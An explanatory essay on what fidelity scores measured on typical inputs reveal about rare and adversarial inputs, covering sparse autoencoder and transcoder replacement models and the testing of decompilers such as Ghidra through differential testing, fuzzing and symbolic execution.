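# Fidelity measured on typical inputs and what it says about rare and adversarial ones: decompilers and neural-network replacement models

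## What fidelity measures and how far a sample can bound it

Fidelity is how closely a copy of a system matches the original on a stated set of inputs. Engineers make such copies when the original is hard to read. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into something like its original source code. A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some parts for more interpretable parts trained to imitate them. The usual test for both is to give the original and the copy the same inputs and compare their outputs. Those inputs are nearly always a sample, usually of ordinary cases. The people who rely on the copy often care about unusual cases, such as the one packet that crashes a server or the one phrasing that gets a harmful answer out of a chatbot.

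### Decompilers and differential testing

When a compiler translates source code into machine code, it discards much of the original information, including variable types, function boundaries and control structures such as loops. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, give this loss as a main reason why decompilation is still difficult after decades of work. Analysts decompile because they often have no source code, for example when they want to know what a piece of malware does or to patch a vulnerability in a product whose vendor ships only binaries. Traditional decompilers such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra work in stages. They disassemble the bytes into instructions, lift those into an intermediate representation, recover which blocks of code can follow which, infer types, and print C-like text. Neural decompilers, which date from 2018, learn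 the translation from examples. Both kinds can produce readable code that behaves differently from the original program.

The standard check on this is differential testing, which runs two programs that should behave alike on the same inputs and compares the results. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes the method, drawing on experience with C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. Its main advantage is that testers don't have to work out the right answer to each test in advance. If one compiler gives a different result from the others, it may have a bug. A machine can run millions of these comparisons. To test a decompiler, a tester recompiles its output and runs it alongside the original program.

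How much this tests depends on the inputs. McKeeman's random strings of characters rarely got past the lexer, the first stage of a compiler, which splits text into words and symbols. Reaching deeper code required a generator that wrote type-correct C programs, with a probability attached to each grammar rule. Those probabilities shape the test distribution, the population of inputs from which the test cases come. Coverage describes which inputs, program constructs or behaviours a set of tests exercises, and McKeeman's simplest measure of it was which statements ran. McKeeman also reported that developers responded to bugs found with odd inputs by saying "Nobody would do that." That is a reasonable response when the users are customers, but not when they are attackers, who will try such inputs deliberately.

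### Replacement models and their parts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In between, a stack of layers works on a long vector of numbers, called activations, at each token position. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A single neuron in an MLP can respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look instead for features, which are learned directions in the activations that often match concepts a person can recognise.

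A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the simplest tool for finding features. In the notation of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an encoder maps an activation vector x to a code z, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the code:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and offsets b, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A penalty during training pushes most entries of z to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. Each entry of z has its own direction in the decoder, and these directions form the dictionary. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

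A transcoder stands in for a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes the network's activations at one point. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few features are active at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They replaced all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and left attention unchanged, which gave them a replacement model whose steps they could trace from feature to feature. Researchers do this tracing to find a circuit, a subset of a network's components that, according to the researcher, carries out one task.

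The transcoder is trained on activations from the original network, but in the replacement model each layer receives activations that earlier substitutes have already distorted. Ameisen and colleagues call these activations "off-distribution" and note that errors can compound from layer to layer. So even on ordinary text, the parts of a replacement model receive inputs somewhat different from their training data.

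### The usual scores

Top-token agreement is the share of inputs on which the original and the replacement rank the same next token first. For an 18-layer language model, the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained reached 50%. They drew prompts at random from text like that used for pretraining, then kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, measured on its own, much smaller set of prompts. The two figures cannot be compared directly, because the inputs differ and filtering out easy tokens probably lowers agreement a great deal.

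Agreement on the top token ignores everything below first place. KL divergence compares the two distributions in full. If the original gives token t probability p(t) and the replacement gives it r(t), then

KL = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / r(t) ),

summed over all tokens and measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and never negative. For a sense of scale, take a case where the original is certain of the next token. A divergence of 0.05 nats then means the replacement gives that token about 95%, and a divergence of 5 nats means it gives less than 1%.

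Loss recovered scores an SAE by its effect on prediction. Researchers splice the SAE into the network, so that later layers receive the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that actually came next. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the score as

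loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss),

where the zeroed loss comes from replacing the activations with zeros. A perfect SAE gets 100% and one that always outputs zeros gets 0%. The baseline does a lot of the work here. If the original loss is 3.0 nats, the spliced loss 3.1 and the zeroed loss 13, the score is 99%. With a zeroed loss of 4, the same damage would score 90%. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a KL score built the same way, with KL divergence in place of loss. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the change in loss as its main measure of fidelity.

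Explained variance measures how closely a reconstruction matches the activations, without measuring the effect on the output. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) defines it as one minus the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the mean squared distance of the activations from their average. The paper's replacement layers for a chess network all scored above 0.6 on a randomly sampled dataset. The measure's weakness is that it weights errors in all directions equally. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equally sparse codes while each preserves some information better than the other.

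A good score on any of these measures doesn't show how the copy gets its results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen. The frozen versions did only modestly worse on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and a variant that allowed the decoder small adjustments came close to the trained SAEs and sometimes beat them. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back in as fixed corrections, so the resulting "local" replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer the same way. To test that, which they call mechanistic faithfulness, they perturb both models and compare the effects. They liken the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at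 one point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose a tester runs 300,000 inputs through both systems and finds no difference. This proves that the systems agree on those 300,000 inputs. If the tester drew the inputs independently from the test distribution, statistics can also support the claim that the systems agree on nearly all inputs from that distribution. People usually want agreement on every input, which a sample can disprove but cannot establish unless it includes every possible input.

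In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra describes a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the multiplier as a black box can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of "critical" multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* rightly adds that a function with few enough possible inputs can be tested exhaustively, and that a test does prove the absence of bugs on the inputs it tried.

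Let p be the true rate of disagreement under the test distribution. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one disagreement. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had an adverse event, for samples larger than about 30. A sample of 300,000 inputs with no disagreements therefore bounds the rate at about 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. A service that handled a billion inputs a day from that distribution could still produce 10,000 disagreements daily.

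Samples for replacement models are often smaller than they look. The agent-memory study scored each of its replacements on 50 prompts per stage, and even 50 agreements out of 50 would be consistent with a 6% disagreement rate. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) by default measures loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. That gives 409,600 token positions, but positions in the same passage share a topic and a style, so they are far from independent. The bound from a clean run lies somewhere between about 1 in 137,000, if every position counted separately, and about 1 in 1,070, if only sequences counted.

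A stronger bound requires proportionally more testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how much for a system, such as an aircraft controller, whose probability of failure on a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They found that methods that predict reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs also need tens or hundreds of thousands of years of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are relatively modest.

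### What software testers infer from silence

Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reports that practitioners want to know how much assurance they get from a fuzzing campaign that finds no bugs, and when they can safely stop. The relevant quantity is the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals a bug when none has done so yet.

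*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology. An ecologist who has trapped insects in a rainforest can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to an unseen species, mainly from the number of species caught only once. In a program, the species are coverage elements, such as branches or execution paths. The method rests on the hypothesis that rare behaviours already seen provide information about rarer ones not yet seen. Böhme tested it by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates had reasonably low bias.

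*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) bounds the residual risk by the probability that the next input reaches new code, which is at most the expected number of new code elements it reaches. The older Good-Turing estimator estimates that expected number by dividing the number of elements seen exactly once by the number of runs. After a single run that touches 23 blocks of code, the estimate is 23, which is useless as a probability. In Lee and Böhme's hypothetical example, the hundredth run enters a long branch for the first time, and the older estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21. Their own estimator instead counts the runs that contain at least one element seen exactly once, and it rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

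This estimate improves on 3/n because it uses what the tests touched as well as the fact that none failed. It is still a probability for the next input drawn from the fuzzer's own distribution, and Böhme's hypothesis is explicitly about species within the fuzzer's search space.

### How much an average can hide

The 3/n bound applies only when a sample contains no mismatches, which is rare for replacement models. A model that matches the original's top token half the time is far from meeting that condition, so researchers report an average error instead. An average only weakly limits the error on a particular class of inputs.

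Let E be the mean error over the test distribution, and let a class of inputs make up a share q of it. Then

E = q × (mean error in the class) + (1 − q) × (mean error elsewhere).

If errors cannot be negative, as with KL divergence, the second term is at least zero, so the mean error in the class is at most E/q. If E is 0.05 nats, a good score, and the class accounts for 1 input in 10,000, this bound is 0.05/0.0001 = 500 nats. Even a replacement that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a divergence of at most ln(100,000), about 11.5 nats, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

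Conversely, if the replacement fails on the whole class with a divergence of 5 nats, giving less than 1% probability to tokens the original is certain of, this adds 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005 nats to the average. That is 1% of a score of 0.05 and easily lost in sampling noise. The sample also has a fair chance of containing no member of the class. The table gives these quantities for E = 0.05, treating the 3,200 sequences of SAEBench as independent draws and the class as a property of whole sequences.

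| Share of the class | Largest mean error the average allows | What a 5-nat error on the class adds to the average | Chance that 3,200 draws miss the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 nats | 0.05 nats | practically nil |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 nats | 0.005 nats | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 nats | 0.0005 nats | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 nats | 0.00005 nats | 97% |

In the first row, a 5-nat failure would account for the entire average error, so the score rules out anything worse. By the second row, it no longer rules out any failure that matters. Reporting a high percentile of the error instead of the mean helps with classes larger than the cut-off, but not with smaller ones.

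Loss recovered is weaker still, because the E/q bound does not hold for it. On a single token, the replacement can by luck assign more probability than the original did to the word that came next, which makes its loss lower and its "error" negative. Such gains on common text can offset losses on a rare class in the average.

Average fidelity can hide worse fidelity on a class of inputs, even when the class is ordinary. Deshpande trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model. One SAE in each pair had an extra training objective, meant to preserve information that simple linear readouts can recover. These SAEs passed a test for being no worse than the ordinary ones on average KL divergence over natural text, but they did worse on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model has to work out which of two named people receives something.

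### Moving to another distribution

Often the inputs of interest are a different mix, and the same reasoning extends to that case. Write P for the test distribution, Q for the new one and e(x) for the error on input x. The mean error under Q is

Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × e(x),

which is at most the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) times the mean error under P. If no input is more than ten times as common under Q as under P, a mean error of 0.05 nats can grow to 0.5 at worst. That is a useful guarantee for a moderate shift, say from general web text to a site where people ask a lot of programming questions, provided the questions themselves resemble those on the web. The E/q bound is a special case: when Q is just P restricted to a class with share q, every ratio within the class is 1/q.

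The guarantee fails at any input x where P(x) is zero and Q(x) is positive. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) has no finite value there, and the error at x can be anything without changing the mean under P. SAEBench has a small and harmless example. Its evaluations mask the special tokens for start of text, end of text, and padding, because some SAEs were never trained on them. An SAE could therefore fail completely at those positions and still get a perfect score.

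### Rare, off-distribution and adversarial inputs

Rare, off-distribution and adversarial inputs undermine the bounds in different ways and need different remedies.

A rare input has a small positive probability under the test distribution, so the bounds still hold for it but are loose. Larger samples tighten them. To show that a replacement disagrees on fewer than 1% of a class, a tester needs about 300 examples from that class with no disagreements. If the class makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, that takes about 3 million draws from the full distribution. Collecting or generating members of the class directly takes far less work, but the result then applies to the class as the collector imagined it.

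An off-distribution input is one unlike those on which researchers trained or scored the replacement. At the extreme, P gives it zero probability, so no number of draws from P will produce it, and testers can reach it only by changing the test distribution. In practice, off-distribution inputs are hard to separate from rare ones, because almost any string of text has some tiny probability of appearing on the web, but for such a string a bound of a million nats is no more useful than no bound.

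An adversarial input is one that a person or search procedure chose to produce a failure, though the text itself may look ordinary. Because the input is chosen, the relevant quantity is the maximum error rather than the mean. For example, a program might have a hidden branch that runs only when the user enters one particular 64-bit number, and its decompiled version might lack that branch. Random testing will in practice never find the difference, and the 3/n bound on the disagreement rate will be correct, but a person who knows the number can trigger the difference every time. In the reweighting bound, an attacker's Q can put all its probability on one input x, which makes the ratio 1/P(x). A prompt of 20 tokens, at a typical 3 nats of surprise per token, has a probability of about e^−60, or 10^−26, so the ratio is about 10^26.

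An attacker can search for an input that triggers an error without knowing one in advance. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, analyse fuzzers that use feedback from earlier runs to choose later inputs. The probability that such a fuzzer discovers a given error rises during the campaign, so an estimate that assumes a fixed probability will understate how likely a guided search is to find one. Attackers on language models also learn from their failed attempts.

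### Shared structure

Fidelity on typical inputs can still be evidence about other inputs. The bounds describe the worst case, in which errors fall wherever they do the most harm. Programs and networks reuse the same parts across inputs, and any inference beyond the sample has to rely on that reuse. Dijkstra argued similarly that if black-box testing cannot establish the multiplier's correctness, the remaining hope is to take "the structure of the mechanism into account".

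The reweighting bound can be tighter if the error on an input depends only on which mechanism handles it, so that inputs handled by the same mechanism have the same mean error under P and under Q. One can then take the ratio over mechanisms instead of over individual inputs. Suppose a decompiler translates every counting loop with one routine, 40% of test cases exercise this routine, and an unfamiliar program exercises it every time. If the program had no chance of appearing in the tests, the ratio over inputs is infinite. The ratio over mechanisms is still 1/0.4, or 2.5, so a disagreement rate of 1 in 100,000 on the tests becomes at most 1 in 40,000 on the program.

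The conclusion then depends on whether the grouping is right. If the loop routine has a separate path for counters that run past the largest representable integer, there are two mechanisms, and the tests may have exercised only one. Butler and Finelli show how long a wrong assumption of this sort can go undetected. Engineers sometimes run several separately written versions of a program and use the majority output, assuming that the versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two will fail simultaneously about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no simultaneous failure, and the data would seem to support the assumption. In an experiment Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions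 failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts.

A replacement model's dictionary may work well on a rare input that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way, because each feature has had plenty of training data. It does worse when the handling of the input depends on a direction that the dictionary never learned. Training makes such gaps more likely for rare inputs, which also barely affect the fidelity score. SAEs and transcoders learn by minimising average reconstruction error under a sparsity penalty, so a direction that matters on 1 token in 10,000 has a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the training objective. A dictionary of limited size can achieve a lower average error by using its entries for more common directions.

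Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that transcoders and similar tools approximate a network with functions of a different form from its own, which makes it hard to predict how the network's algorithm will behave on a distribution other than the one studied. Their alternative divides the network's actual parameters into pieces that add up to the original. It trains the division so that removing supposedly unneeded pieces preserves the output, even when an adversary chooses which ones to remove. They have applied it to a language model of 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The adversary attacks the decomposition only on the training inputs, so the method strengthens the case that the copy shares the original's structure, but it is still necessary to compare the two on the rare inputs themselves.

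## Decompilers tested by running their output

A decompiler's input is a whole program, so testing a decompiler by running its output requires both a sample of programs to decompile and a sample of run-time inputs for each program. A test can miss a bug because no sampled program contains the code that triggers it, or because no sampled run-time input makes the faulty output behave differently from the original program.

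### The round trip

Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2020), in *Java Decompiler Diversity and its Application to Meta-decompilation*, tested eight decompilers for Java. They used 14 Java projects, which came with 25,019 tests, and put each source file through the same steps:

1. Compile the source into bytecode, the instruction format that Java programs run from.
2. Decompile the bytecode.
3. Recompile the decompiler's output.
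4. Compare the new bytecode with the original. If the two match, the programs are equivalent and nobody needs to run them.
5. Otherwise, run the project's own tests on the recompiled code.

For the best decompiler, 84% of classes (the units that make up Java code) recompiled and 78% passed the tests. Harrand and colleagues call a pass "semantic equivalence modulo inputs", meaning that the original and recompiled programs behave the same on the test inputs. They call output that recompiles but behaves differently "deceptive", because it can mislead someone trying to understand the original. The tests ran code from only 2,397 of the 3,928 compiled classes. Some of the others, such as interfaces, contain no code to run.

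### What each step leaves out

These tests are limited first by the choice of programs. Testers of C decompilers often use Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. DecFuzzer (Liu and Wang, 2020) runs Csmith with many features switched off. According to *FuzzFlesh* (Gorzynski and Donaldson), the settings exclude arrays, pointers, structs (records that group several values), unions and `long long` integers, and allow only one function besides the main one. These restrictions make the decompiled code more likely to recompile. DecFuzzer's programs also lack switch statements, text strings and floating-point constants, according to *BIN2WRONG* (Yang and Nagy). Most of these features are common. In the real C programs that Zou, Khan and colleagues collected for *D-Helix*, 70% of functions contain a pointer and 20% use a struct.

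Compiler settings narrow the test further. At `-O0` a compiler optimises little, so the machine code follows the source closely, while at higher settings it merges, reorders and deletes code. Abusabha and Hwang note that DecFuzzer's evaluation covered mostly x86 programs compiled at `-O0`. Yang and Nagy reviewed four earlier testing tools and found that none used more than two compilers or tried any executable format except the Linux one. Their own tool varies the source while also switching among six compilers, three executable formats and 5,183 optimisations. It found 48 new bugs in seven decompilers, and developers have so far confirmed 30. One of the bugs led the makers of Binary Ninja, a commercial decompiler, to overhaul how it structures code.

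Many of the programs that are left then drop out because decompilers produce code for people to read, and much of it does not compile. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which 30–50% of Hex-Rays output recompiled, compared with under 6% of output from the other decompilers. Zou and colleagues found that an ordinary compiler accepted 24.9% of the functions that Ghidra produced. Their tool, which patches the code using the compiler's error messages, raised the share to 72.4%. Most of the remaining functions failed because the decompiler had got their types wrong. Since the excluded functions often have known faults, a score computed on the rest probably overstates the decompiler's fidelity. Patching can also add errors, because the tool sometimes has to give an undefined variable a default type and value.

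Recompilation can also stop working as software changes. When Gorzynski and Donaldson ran DecFuzzer with the latest Ghidra plugin, none of its programs recompiled, so the tool could no longer detect wrong output.

The last limit is the choice of run-time inputs. A project's own tests cover the cases its developers thought of. *DecompileBench* (2025) describes a broader check that puts decompiled functions back into the original program, fuzzes the whole program and compares its behaviour with the original's. This check finds an error only if the fuzzer reaches the decompiled function with a value that the function handles incorrectly.

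### Testing control flow

Gorzynski and Donaldson built FuzzFlesh to test how well decompilers recover control flow, the order in which a program's pieces run. FuzzFlesh generates a random graph, in which each node is a block of code and each arrow is a possible jump, and picks a random path through it. It then writes a program that should follow this path and record every block it visits. After decompiling and recompiling the program, FuzzFlesh runs it and checks the record against the planned path. Because the programs do almost nothing else, they recompile easily but cannot reveal other kinds of errors, such as those in arithmetic.

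FuzzFlesh found 12 previously unknown bugs in four decompilers. Six caused the decompiler to produce a wrong program, and the other six caused it to produce no program from code it should have been able to handle. One of the Ghidra bugs involved a switch statement, which chooses among several branches according to a number. The machine code had five destinations, but the decompiled code had only four because the case for 0 was missing. A run that never chose case 0 would not have shown the error. DecFuzzer generates no switch statements in its source programs, so it could not have found this bug through one.

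### Comparing formulas instead of runs

Zou and colleagues' tool, D-Helix, removes most of the dependence on run-time inputs. It applies symbolic execution to both the original function and the decompiled one, running each with unknowns in place of its arguments and building a formula for the return value along each path. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations, to check whether any arguments make the two return values differ.

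In a small example from the paper, one function returns 1 if its argument is 7 or 15 and 0 otherwise. The other clears one bit of the argument and returns 1 if the result is 7. Clearing that bit turns 15 into 7 and leaves 7 unchanged, so the solver finds no argument for which they return different results. This proves the functions equivalent for all 256 possible arguments without running either one.

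On real code, D-Helix compares only return values, so a function that returns the right value but writes the wrong data to memory can pass. If the analysis takes too long, D-Helix stops following any path that is about to take the same branch a third time. It cannot handle floating-point instructions, and it treats global variables as constants. It also assumes the decompiler's first translation of the machine code is correct, so it cannot detect errors made at that stage.

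Zou and colleagues used D-Helix to test two decompilers, Ghidra and angr, on 2,004 compiled files from eight projects, including the cryptography library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. They found 4,515 incorrectly decompiled functions out of about 93,000. Angr accounts for about nine-tenths of these errors, so the combined figures, which Asjad cites as evidence about Ghidra, mostly reflect angr.

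| | Ghidra | angr | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions decompiled | about 55,400 | about 37,600 | about 93,000 |
| Functions recompiled | 40,129 | 16,910 | 57,039 |
| Functions compared | 36,628 | 15,877 | 52,505 |
| Functions flagged as wrong | 443 | 4,071 | 4,514 |
| Flagged, as a share of those compared | 1.2% | 25.6% | 8.6% |

The separate counts add up to one less than the headline figure. D-Helix compared only about 52,500 of the 93,000 functions, so the error rate among the functions it checked is 8.6%, not 4.9%. A manual check of 200 functions for each decompiler suggested that most of D-Helix's verdicts were right. Its false alarms came from simplifications in the symbolic execution, and it missed some errors because it relied on the decompiler's own list of each function's arguments.

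### Repairing the Coreutils programs

In *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, Huang, Liu and Chi (2026) applied the round trip to complete programs. They used a language model to help repair decompiled C for 104 programs from GNU Coreutils, the standard set of small command-line tools on Linux. The compiler's error messages first guided the repairs until the code recompiled. Each recompiled program then had to pass a "test gate" of quick smoke checks and tests from the official Coreutils suite. If it failed, the model received a summary of the differences, and the program had up to three rounds of further repair.

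Of the 104 programs, 91 passed the gate, 9 did not recompile within the allowed attempts, and 4 recompiled but failed. Another program shows why the official tests were necessary. It recompiled and passed the smoke checks but at first passed only 2 of its 5 official tests, with differences in its output, exit status and help text. Two rounds of repair fixed these differences.

The 91 passes show that each repaired program behaves like the original on its assigned tests. That is a useful result for complete programs, which need working option tables, error messages and shared data as well as correct individual functions. It is weak evidence about the decompiler's accuracy, because the code that passed had already been repaired.

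The passes are also weaker evidence about untested inputs than the same number of passes on fresh tests would be, because the official tests that decided whether a program passed had also guided its repair. A repair could have fixed the tested case and left the underlying fault in place. Huang and colleagues checked the repaired code for branches that recognised particular tests, which rules out the crudest form of this problem. Holding back some official tests until the end would have given a better estimate, but the samples would still be small. Even if five tests were random draws from normal use and had played no part in the repair, five passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule.

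### Two wrong constants

One of the Ghidra bugs that Zou and colleagues traced shows how an error can depend on a particular combination of steps. Slightly simplified, the original code was:

```c
char c = getchar();
if (c < 128) { ... }
```

Ghidra's version was equivalent to:

```c
int i = getchar();
if ((char)i < -128) { ... }
```

The code in braces runs for every ordinary letter and digit in the original, but it never runs in the decompiled version because a `char` cannot be less than −128.

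Ghidra began with the opposite condition, `128 <= i`. One rule replaced `<=` with `<` by subtracting one from the constant, which gave `127 < i`. A second rule, which stores constants in fewer bits where they fit, shortened 127 from 32 bits to 8 because a signed byte holds values from −128 to 127. A later step, meant to make the code easier to read, swapped the branches and reversed the condition to `i < 128`. The number 128 does not fit in a signed byte, but Ghidra did not widen the constant again, and the 8-bit pattern for 128 means −128 when read as a signed number. Turning off either of the first two rules removes the bug.

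A set of test programs could exercise every line of all three steps without revealing this error, because the steps have to act on the same comparison and its constant has to be exactly at the limit of the signed byte range. But once a program contains such a comparison, almost any run-time input will reveal the error.

Another bug in the same study is harder to expose at run time. A function called `is_fatal` takes a one-byte argument, `code`, and its original version contains this test:

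```c
((1LL << (code & 0x3f)) & 0x1000000000000U) != 0
```

The expression takes the lowest six bits of `code`, shifts the number 1 left by that many places, and checks whether it lands on bit 48. This happens for four of the 256 possible values (48, 112, 176 and 240). Ghidra left out the `LL` suffix that makes the 1 a 64-bit number, so the decompiled code shifts a 32-bit number by 48 places. This is undefined in C, and Zou and colleagues report that the test comes out false where the original is true. A tester who tried 100 random values of `code` would have about a one in five chance of missing all four. Ghidra's developers have fixed this bug.

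### Do bugs cluster in rare constructs?

If decompiler bugs occurred mostly in rare constructs, a good score on typical programs would at least be a reliable guide to other typical programs. The constant at the edge of a byte is one such construct. Several of the FuzzFlesh bugs involved another, loops with more than one entry point, which Java bytecode can express but Java source code cannot express directly.

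The functions that D-Helix flagged in Ghidra's output mostly don't fit it. Zou and colleagues sorted them by cause:

| What Ghidra got wrong | Distinct bugs | Functions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Types | 3 | 222 |
| Structs | 1 | 130 |
| A function's arguments or return type | 7 | 63 |
| Missing instructions | 1 | 18 |
| Constants | 3 | 6 |
| Where a function ends | 1 | 4 |

Types and structs account for 352 of the 443 functions, or 79%. Every C program has types, and a fifth of the functions in the test set use structs. Angr's errors were even more basic. It produced a header but no body for 30% of a sample of 500 functions that D-Helix had flagged. It also had no code to handle SETcc instructions, which store the result of a comparison and are common in compiled programs.

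Wrong constants account for 3 of Ghidra's 16 bugs but only 6 of the 443 affected functions. The number of affected functions matters more to someone reading ordinary code. But an attacker needs only one bug, and a bug that affects 2 functions in 36,000 may be as useful as one that affects 130.

The types of bug each study found also depend heavily on where its testers looked. Gorzynski and Donaldson compared their FuzzFlesh results with DecFuzzer's. DecFuzzer mainly found bugs involving types and optimisations, and none in control-flow recovery. Ten of the 12 bugs FuzzFlesh found concerned control flow. Both tools had tested Ghidra.

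Coverage measurements help explain the difference. Ghidra's decompiler has about 71,600 lines of code. In an eight-hour run of each tool, FuzzFlesh alone reached 12,700 of these lines, DecFuzzer alone reached 6,300, and both reached 12,800. Neither reached the remaining 39,800 (56%). Coverage had levelled off after two hours, so longer runs of the same generators would probably have added little. Floating-point errors are absent from the D-Helix results for a similar reason. Zou and colleagues noticed that both decompilers had trouble with floating-point operations, but D-Helix could not analyse them.

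Yang and Nagy collected 64 reports of wrong behaviour from the issue trackers of well-known decompilers. Many concern if/else branches, loops, switch statements, function arguments and local variables. Unlike FuzzFlesh's sample, which leans towards strange control flow, this one leans towards common constructs because people report the errors they run into.

These studies found many decompiler bugs in everyday constructs, so they don't support the claim that such bugs are mainly a problem of rare ones. They also left large parts of the decompilers untested. Developers fix the bugs that testers and users report, so over time the remaining bugs may tend to be in constructs that few people have tried.

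### Ordinary programs and hostile ones

In *Compiler Fuzzing: How Much Does It Matter?* (2019), Marcozzi and colleagues asked whether the compiler bugs that fuzzers find affect real programs. The question is reasonable because fuzzers produce code that few people would write, so a bug they find can be real without mattering to anyone who uses the compiler.

Some of the evidence on decompilers is reassuring. Liu and Wang found 1,423 inputs that triggered decompilation errors and identified 13 bugs, but still concluded that researchers had become too pessimistic about decompilers, according to their abstract on the conference-programme site Researchr. In the D-Helix figures for Ghidra, which also come from real programs, 98.8% of the functions compared showed no difference in return value. That is good enough for many purposes, such as learning roughly how an old program works when its source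 code is lost, but less reassuring for an analyst who needs every detail to be right. At an error rate of 1.2%, someone reading 50 functions would have a 46% chance of seeing at least one wrong one, if the errors were independent.

This is less reassuring when an adversary chooses the program. A malware author benefits if an analyst's decompiler gets the program wrong. The author also controls the source code, the compiler and its settings, and can write parts of the program by hand in assembly language. Ghidra is free to download, so the author can run the round trip privately and keep a program on which it fails, even if such programs are rare in ordinary software.

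Gorzynski and Donaldson checked whether another tool, JD-Tester, could find bugs that FuzzFlesh had found in Java decompilers. JD-Tester did not find them in two hours, whereas FuzzFlesh found them almost immediately. The comparison involved very few bugs, but it suggests that a generator aimed at the right kind of code can quickly find failures that a general one misses.

An attacker would also need the failure to hide something useful. The missing switch case could have done so if a malicious program had used the number 0 for a secret command, because the decompiled code would have shown the other four commands and no sign of the fifth. An attacker could also falsify the debugging records that compilers can leave in a program, which Ghidra uses to work out a function's arguments. Zou and colleagues corrected 26 functions by making Ghidra ignore these records, some of which were wrong because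 of compiler errors.

### A decompiler with a proof

*DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a decompiler whose correctness does not depend on test runs. It works on the output of CompCert, a C compiler whose developers have proved that it preserves the behaviour of the programs it compiles. The decompiler reverses CompCert's work in nine stages. In many of these stages, one part of the software searches for a plausible reconstruction and a separate part, the validator, accepts or rejects it. The search can use guesswork because the researchers have proved in Rocq, a system for writing computer-checked proofs, that the validators accept only correct reconstructions.

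In the first stage, the validator runs CompCert's assembly generator on the proposed reconstruction and accepts the reconstruction only if the output is identical to the user's assembly program. CompCert's existing proof then guarantees that the reconstruction and the assembly program behave alike on every run-time input. Harrand and colleagues similarly checked whether recompiled bytecode matched the original, but they had no proof about the compiler.

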